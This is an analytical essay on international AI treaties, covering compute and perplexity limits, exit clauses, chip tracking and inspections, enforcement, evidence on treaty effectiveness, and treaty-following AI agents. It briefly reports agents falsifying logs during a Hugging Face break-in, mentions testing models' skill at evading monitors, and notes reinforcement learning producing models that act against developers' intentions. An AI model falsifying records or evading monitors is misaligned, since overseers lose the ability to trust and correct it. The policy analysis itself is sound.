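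Pachocki suggests that labs agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross it until they reached a specific goal in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made this a company proposal on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits would rise as safeguards improved, and the first would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI gave no number for the limit. It also did not say who would enforce it or what governments would do, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

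Perplexity has two advantages as a measure for a treaty. A lab can track it during training and stop at an agreed value, before anyone has to test what the finished model can do. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a count of operations does not. A METR employee, speaking in a personal capacity, made the second point in a comment that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

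Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own, but found three problems with using perplexity as a limit. First, perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, labs reward the model for solving problems or writing working code, which can add much ability without changing perplexity. Kaplan compared OpenAI's scores with Anthropic's internal index of ability, and IT之家 reports these figures.

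| Model | Log-perplexity | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

The second problem Kaplan raises is that a lab could change its training to worsen the perplexity score without weakening the model. The third is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

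OpenAI had already answered part of this. Pachocki conceded in an essay that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning and that scores are hard to compare between labs, and so asked for other measurements too. The two companies therefore disagree less than the exchange suggests. Kaplan would add tests of a fully trained model's abilities and its skill at evading monitors, and would measure how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan also wants outside auditors based in the labs, and a delay before a lab uses a new model to build the next one.

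Kaplan's figures are a convincing case against relying on perplexity alone. But most of Kaplan's tests would come after training and would be as noisy as METR's. A sensible treaty might use compute to decide which labs to monitor, perplexity to decide when a lab must stop and report, and tests of ability to decide whether the lab may continue.

The proposal would need a lot of work before states could use it. InfoCom points out that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's scores, because they come from the company's private code. A treaty body would need a shared set of texts that did not favour English-speaking or Chinese labs, and it would have to keep them secret so that labs could not train on them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published proposals for legislation on the same day as OpenAI's post. According to thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he presented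 them as a minimum. A national law could test these measures on American labs before diplomats tried to agree on them with China.

### How long it lasts and how a state leaves

In a July 2026 paper, Finke considers what should end a limit on AI, a question most drafts barely discuss. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap the compute used to train a model, but that some weaker AI powers have not joined. Unlike Scher and colleagues, Finke does not assume a ban on research, so models would keep improving through better data and methods. The parties would raise the cap in steps as the danger fell.

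None of the past treaties Finke surveyed sets conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose. Most only set out how an unhappy member can leave. An AI treaty needs conditions for ending, because its members would be giving up large benefits and would want to know when they could have them back.

Finke judges possible conditions for lifting a cap mainly by how well they track the danger, but also by how much freedom they leave governments, whether everyone can tell when they are met, and whether states have used them before. A fixed expiry date is simple and familiar, but AI may not be safe by then, and labs could spend the final year preparing to rush ahead when the cap ends. A period without serious AI incidents is easy to check. But a few quiet years under a cap would be weak evidence of what would happen without one, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could stage an incident.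 Progress in safety research is the most accurate guide, but governments would probably have to rely on a panel of experts to judge it, and they might not share the panel's view of which risks matter.

The paper recommends a compromise in which the treaty would last five years, and a new organisation would use that time to propose conditions for raising the cap. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions within five years, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. Finke compares this with the Vienna ozone convention, which put off its detailed limits until states knew more. The proposed treaty would instead apply its limits from the start and put off only the conditions for relaxing them.

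A state could leave earlier, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events required it. Finke has in mind a country outside the treaty that gets enough chips to catch up. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have roughly that long to respond. START I required six months' notice and New START three.

A member could use the clause to escape the treaty's limits by quietly preparing a large training run, declaring an emergency and legally starting the run four months later. Finke would keep the clause only because some states might stay outside the treaty, and would drop it if none of those states could build frontier AI. The paper cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which had no such clause. But Japan gave notice in 1934 under that treaty's ordinary exit rule, and the limits lapsed two years later.

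Five years is also hard to defend. Scher and colleagues think that might be too short, and want safety researchers to have a years-long record of success before anyone lifts the limits. But Gan estimates that a verified pause might not last even two years.

A more serious weakness of Finke's treaty is that it expires by default. A government that wanted to race could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait. Finke wants all parties to agree on the conditions so that they are neither too strict nor too lax, and suggests that a smaller group could decide if unanimity looks unlikely. That would stop a minor member from blocking the others, but the group would almost certainly include the United States and China, and either could still block agreement until the treaty expired.

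## Checking compliance and enforcing an agreement

A cap on training restrains a government only if it expects other states to notice a breach and respond. Suppose a treaty forbids any training run above 10²⁵ operations, and State A suspects State B of breaking it because chip makers' records list 2,000 H100 chips delivered to State B that appear in none of its declared data centres. At half their maximum speed, those chips could exceed the cap in about 58 days. But they could also be unused in a warehouse, with the paperwork running late.

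State A could look for more evidence in several places. No AI treaty yet gives anyone the right to collect this evidence, so the last column covers only whether each method is ready.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it tends to miss | Secrets at risk | Ready today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | Who bought the chips | What the chips are doing | Customers and expansion plans | Partly |
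| Declared data centres | Where known chips are | Sites the owner left out | Locations and capacity | Yes |
| Satellite images | Large data centres | Small sites, and the kind of work | Few | Yes |
| Power records | Heavy, steady use of electricity | Small sites | Other industrial or military sites | Yes, if utilities cooperate |
| On-site inspection | How many chips a site holds | Undeclared sites | Models, code and security systems | Yes, for counting chips |
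| Monitoring in or beside chips | What the chips compute | Chips without the devices | Few if it is secure, many if not | Mostly not |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden projects and their purpose | Small, loyal teams | Whatever the insider knows | Yes |

### Finding the chips

Sales records are a good place to start checking compliance because few companies can make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that only three firms make the high-speed memory these chips need, and only one, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. An international register could therefore follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre. An agency could hold the register and report only discrepancies, so that rivals would not learn each other's customers and plans.

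A gap of 2,000 chips would stand out only if the register were nearly complete. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, but would still leave around a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch has matched only 15% of the chips to specific buildings, though it looked only for large sites.

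State A can study satellite images without State B's cooperation. In the test that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, software searching satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s use, and missed all four below that level. This is a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better. The missing chips in State B would use about 2 megawatts, so an ordinary satellite search would probably miss them.

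Electricity records could help identify data centres, which use power steadily day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that use more than 0.1 megawatts. If a method wrongly flagged 1% of 10,000 innocent sites, inspectors would go to 100 of them. Satellite images and power records are therefore better for deciding where to look than for proving a breach. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a site deliberately hidden by a government might hold tens of thousands of chips.

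### Checking what the chips are doing

Suppose State B now admits to having the chips and says they run a customer service chatbot. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. The IAEA already monitors nuclear facilities on a large scale, with more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals in place, according to Scher and colleagues. But a camera can show only that the chips are still there, not whether they are running a chatbot.

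To check the work itself, inspectors could use compute accounting. The company keeps a record of every job its chips have run, and inspectors rerun a sample to see whether they get the same results. They then add up the time the jobs took. If State B's 2,000 chips ran for 58 days and the confirmed jobs account for 50, eight days are unexplained. In that time the chips could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the cap, so State A could accept the explanation without knowing what the chips did in those eight days.

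Rerunning a job requires the company's code and data, which it would not want to send to a rival. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest using small clusters of computers that both sides have physically secured. They list building these clusters among the work still to be done. (Their lead author is Mauricio Baker, who also defended the comparison with nuclear inspections.)

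Monitoring built into the chips could give inspectors better evidence of compliance while revealing less of the owner's other information. A chip could keep a protected log of its activity, and software could check the log and report only whether the owner had broken the rule. States could also attach devices that read the traffic between chips or measure their power use. Baker and colleagues expect on-chip monitoring to be the most precise method eventually, but it requires trust in the supplier. China would have to believe that an American-designed chip reported accurately and gave American intelligence no hidden access. Two rivals could instead vet an external device together and add it to existing chips.

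Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one such device in under two years. Baker and colleagues concluded in 2025 that both kinds of monitoring needed substantial further research and that a determined state could probably still defeat them. Scher and Thiergart also describe a simpler measure, limiting how fast data can move between groups of chips. Answering a customer's question needs far less traffic than training a large model, so a chatbot could keep running under such a limit. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the company's code.

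The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues calls for switching off chips that inspectors cannot verify and checking that they stay off. This blunt approach would work technically, but a faulty sensor could shut down a hospital's AI service. The approach would also give governments a strong reason to pay for better monitoring.

### Evidence from people

If State B denied having the chips, the best evidence might come from an engineer who had seen them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) takes the American financial regulator's whistleblower programme as a model. The programme pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests offering asylum to people who report on their own government and to their families.

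Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes among the easiest measures to start, but are unsure how well they would work, since this depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal they are. Reporting a breach would also be less risky for an engineer in a country with a free press than for one in a police state, so the same programme could expose breaches far more often in the first country. Reports should go privately to an agency, because a public accusation could be wrong or reveal trade secrets.

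Combining sources raises the chance of detecting a breach. Three independent checks that each had a 30% chance of catching a breach would together have about a 66% chance. In the earlier payoff example, this would reduce the penalty needed to deter racing from 3.3 to 1.5. In practice, the checks would not be fully independent, because a government with good security would make several of them less likely to succeed.

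### When smaller training runs are enough

All the checks on hardware get weaker as training methods improve. Training a model might take 10,000 chips and three months, at a site just large enough for the satellite test to detect. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, about 1,100 chips could train an equally capable model in the same time two years later. Lowering the cap would make that run illegal again, but the site would still be too small for the satellite test to detect.

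Koopmanschap and Barten find that the search for hidden sites is the first method to fail as the necessary compute falls. Tracking new chips and monitoring known ones still work, though they cost more, because inspectors can follow each chip. The number of chips already missing when the treaty starts therefore matters. Yet the eight proposals they compared focus more on monitoring declared sites than on finding undeclared ones.

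A ban on research would be even harder to check through hardware. Scher cites an analysis which found that about half of the technical advances behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Inspectors would have to rely much more on interviews, auditors based in the labs and software that scans research code for banned work. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. AI systems are also taking over more of the research, so a secret project may need fewer people who could report it.

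Evidence also has to arrive in time. In Gan's main example, a pause is worth its monitoring costs only if the weaker side would need at least about 6.9 months to catch up secretly. If that side started with as much compute as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. These figures depend on Gan's assumptions, but they suggest that a treaty between equals would need faster checks than one between a clear leader and a follower.

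### Who decides that a state is in breach

Someone has to decide whether the evidence shows a breach. A technical agency could report the facts, such as the number of missing chips, and leave that decision to its member states. Nuclear inspectors work this way, and the process can be slow. An Iranian opposition group exposed undeclared nuclear sites in August 2002, but the IAEA's board did not find Iran in breach until September 2005, and the Security Council did not impose sanctions until December 2006. During a similar four-year delay, State B could break the training cap many times.

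A treaty can shorten this by making refusal to cooperate a breach in itself. If State B had to admit inspectors within 72 hours, State A would need to prove only that they were still outside on the fourth day. Baker and colleagues note that members could also presume that a state which refuses has something to hide, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. For short-notice searches like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, Scher suggests approval by an international judge appointed with the host country's consent. That would protect State B from searches without specific grounds, but if the judge took days to decide, people there would have time to clear the building.

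The decision should also distinguish a government's breach from a company's. If a lab in State B did the training without permission, the quickest remedy would be for State B's police to shut the project down. A government that did so promptly and let inspectors watch should be treated very differently from one that had ordered the training. State A might struggle to tell which had happened, since State B's government would probably blame the company in either case.

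Without a common judge, each state decides for itself whether another has broken the treaty. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a material breach of a two-country treaty lets the other side suspend or end it. A breach is material if it violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, and secretly training above the cap would almost certainly qualify. In a larger treaty, State A could act without the others' agreement in two situations. If the breach specially affected State A, it could suspend the treaty between itself and State B. If the treaty was of a kind where such a breach radically changed every party's position, State A could suspend its own obligations towards all the parties.

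But if State A is wrong about the facts, it becomes the one in breach. Governments can also use an accusation to justify a decision they wanted to make anyway. Finke notes that when Russia suspended New START, it accused the United States of not complying. The United States denied it, and no court or agency had the authority to settle the dispute.

### What can follow a breach

The mildest response is to suspend a member's rights. In April 2021 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took away Syria's vote in the organisation over its use of chemical weapons. This formally recorded their judgment but did the Syrian government little harm.

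Denying a state chips would hurt it more. James Baker suggests that members could refuse to supply both states that break an AI agreement and states that never joined. Most countries cannot make advanced chips, so the threat would matter to Brazil or Norway. It would matter much less to China, which has a growing chip industry, or the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. Chips also last several years, so State B could finish its training run long before it needed new ones.

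The response would be faster if the chips needed a regularly renewed licence to keep working. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose such licences, and compare them to taxes that an employer deducts before paying a salary. State B's chips would stop when their licence ran out, so nobody would have to seize them. But whoever issued the licences could switch off another country's computers in an unrelated dispute. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any such action. This would make abuse less likely, but one of State B's allies could then keep the chips running by withholding its approval.

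Members could also restrict trade with State B or bar its AI companies from their markets. This is the best option for a coalition, such as the EU, that controls few chips but has many customers. These measures also hurt the states that impose them, so a government whose exporters depended on State B would want very strong evidence first.

The Security Council could order every UN member to impose sanctions, but any permanent member, including the United States and China, could veto them to protect itself or an ally. Even sanctions already in place depend on the Council's continued support. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored UN sanctions on North Korea. Referral to the Council might work against a small state without a powerful protector, but such a state is unlikely to be training the most dangerous model.

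If the United States or China broke a treaty between them, the main penalty would probably be that the other side started racing again. Gan's model relies on this threat, because a government that finds a breach in time will often prefer resuming development to falling behind. The threat is credible, and carrying it out needs no outside approval. But doing so would end the restraint the treaty was meant to protect, so the threat deters breaches without restoring compliance after one.

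The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues starts with diplomacy and economic sanctions, then allows states to use "other means" to disrupt a superintelligence project, which could include sabotage or even an attack. Outside self-defence, the UN Charter permits force only with the Security Council's approval, and attacking a data centre in a nuclear-armed state could cause the catastrophe that the treaty's supporters fear. A treaty with several smaller penalties would give states options between complaining and escalating.

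### Inducements to join

States are more likely to accept inspections if they get something in return. James Baker proposes a benefit-sharing bargain that would give them access to the most advanced systems for public services and economic development, and help in using them. Kenya's health ministry, for example, could use a frontier model to read X-rays without the country having to build one. Scher and colleagues rely more on access to hardware. Under their draft, members could buy AI chips and keep using them under supervision, while sales to non-members would be refused by default.

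An inducement can double as a penalty if the provider can withdraw it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a recipient state the same day, but it cannot easily take back chips already installed there. The supplier would therefore rather offer access than hardware. A recipient such as Kenya might prefer the chips, because a ministry that depends on remote access can lose it when an American president changes policy.

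*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, identifies enforcing promises to share benefits as a hurdle for any agreement on advanced AI. A country that had stopped developing its own models would have little leverage if the leading states later decided to share less. Delivering some benefits at the start, and letting countries resume development if the rest didn't arrive, would make the bargain fairer.

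Neither the United States nor China needs free models. Each would join mainly to restrain the other, so reliable verification is the most important incentive for both.

### Whether treaties change what states do

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) provides the broadest evidence on this. The team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties, according to Hoffman's account in Democracy Without Borders, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. About 82 of these studies gave enough detail to combine their results. The team analysed 53 treaties, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, a Nautilus interview with co-author Mathieu Poirier.

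The studies measured things as different as trade flows and child labour, so the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, the measured effect divided by its margin of uncertainty, to compare them. Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. The team found no significant benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security.

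Outside trade and finance, an enforcement mechanism was the only design choice associated with better results. Poirier defines this as the possibility of a specific sanction or consequence from a court, committee or other legal authority. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Most research on verification for AI is about oversight and transparency, but this finding suggests that inspectors who can only publish a report would change little. However, a state could not justify sanctions without the inspectors' evidence, so a treaty that threatened penalties but could not detect breaches would be no better.

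Treaties negotiated in smaller groups also tended to do better. Studies that measured a treaty's effects from signing found the largest effects, those that measured from ratification found much smaller ones, and those that measured from entry into force found none. Hoffman and colleagues infer that negotiations and the attention around them may influence governments more than the legal duty does. If they are right, the talks between the United States and China could be useful even if they never produce a treaty. But the larger effects at signing could also arise because governments sign when they have already decided to change.

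The findings have serious limits. The review covered 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties that exist, and researchers may have chosen to study unusual ones. It excluded treaties between two countries, including SALT I, the INF Treaty and New START, the closest precedents for an agreement between the United States and China. Z-statistics also rise with the amount of data, so a small effect can score higher than a large one if more data was collected on it.

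The result on enforcement is an association and may not be causal. Governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. The published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, shows that the team planned to compare enforcement mechanisms before it had its results. This makes a chance result less likely, although the protocol also included several other comparisons and counted public shaming as enforcement, which Poirier's later definition seems to exclude.

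In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman accept that some treaties may appear ineffective only because nobody has studied them rigorously enough. Yet they go further than the evidence when they advise that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

Average results across treaties can also hide individual successes. The environmental policy article *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* credits the Montreal Protocol with ending the use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals in developed countries by 1995 and worldwide by 2010. The treaty restricted trade with countries that had not joined, so its success supports the case for enforcement but counts against judging environmental treaties as a group.

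Nobody seems to have published a detailed rebuttal of the synthesis. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* accepts its findings but still calls a vaccine-sharing treaty essential. That is reasonable if the alternative is to do nothing, but a weak treaty can also do harm. Hoffman and colleagues found that the Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, perhaps because repressive governments gained credit for signing it and faced no penalty for ignoring it. An AI treaty without penalties could have the same effect.

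### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes building compliance into the AI systems that governments use. An agent would follow its instructions unless they required it to violate a particular treaty. If an official in State B told such an agent to start a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, it would refuse, which would prevent the breach instead of punishing it afterwards. State A could also check how State B had designed its agents, and would then need to know less about what they did each day.

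The article argues that an AI agent's actions should count as those of the state that deployed it, so that state could not escape responsibility by blaming the software. It does not propose to make agents legal persons. The agent would interpret the treaty under the ordinary rules of the Vienna Convention, or under special rules written into the treaty, perhaps with a court to settle disagreements. A limit on operations would be fairly easy to apply, but a duty to take "appropriate measures" would be harder, and two agents could interpret it differently, each in favour of the government that built it.

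The technical doubts are more serious. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that a few years of work could probably make the AI systems of that time follow such rules, but that doing the same with more capable systems might be extremely difficult. Agents reportedly falsified logs during the Hugging Face break-in, which adds to these doubts. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* finds that looking inside a model to check whether it follows the rules does not yet give evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

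State A would also need to know that the agent it examined was the one State B used. Secure hardware could in principle confirm this, but Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand a well-resourced government. The proposal therefore depends on some of the same unfinished technology as the inspections it would partly replace. State B could also give the forbidden task to its own engineers, or to an agent without the restriction.

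The article covers agents that states deploy and leaves private agents for later, although companies train almost all frontier models. Armies might also reject an agent that could misread a treaty and refuse a lawful order during an attack. A narrower use would be easier to accept, such as having the agent that schedules training in a declared data centre refuse any job above the cap. Inspectors could test the agent by submitting such a job.
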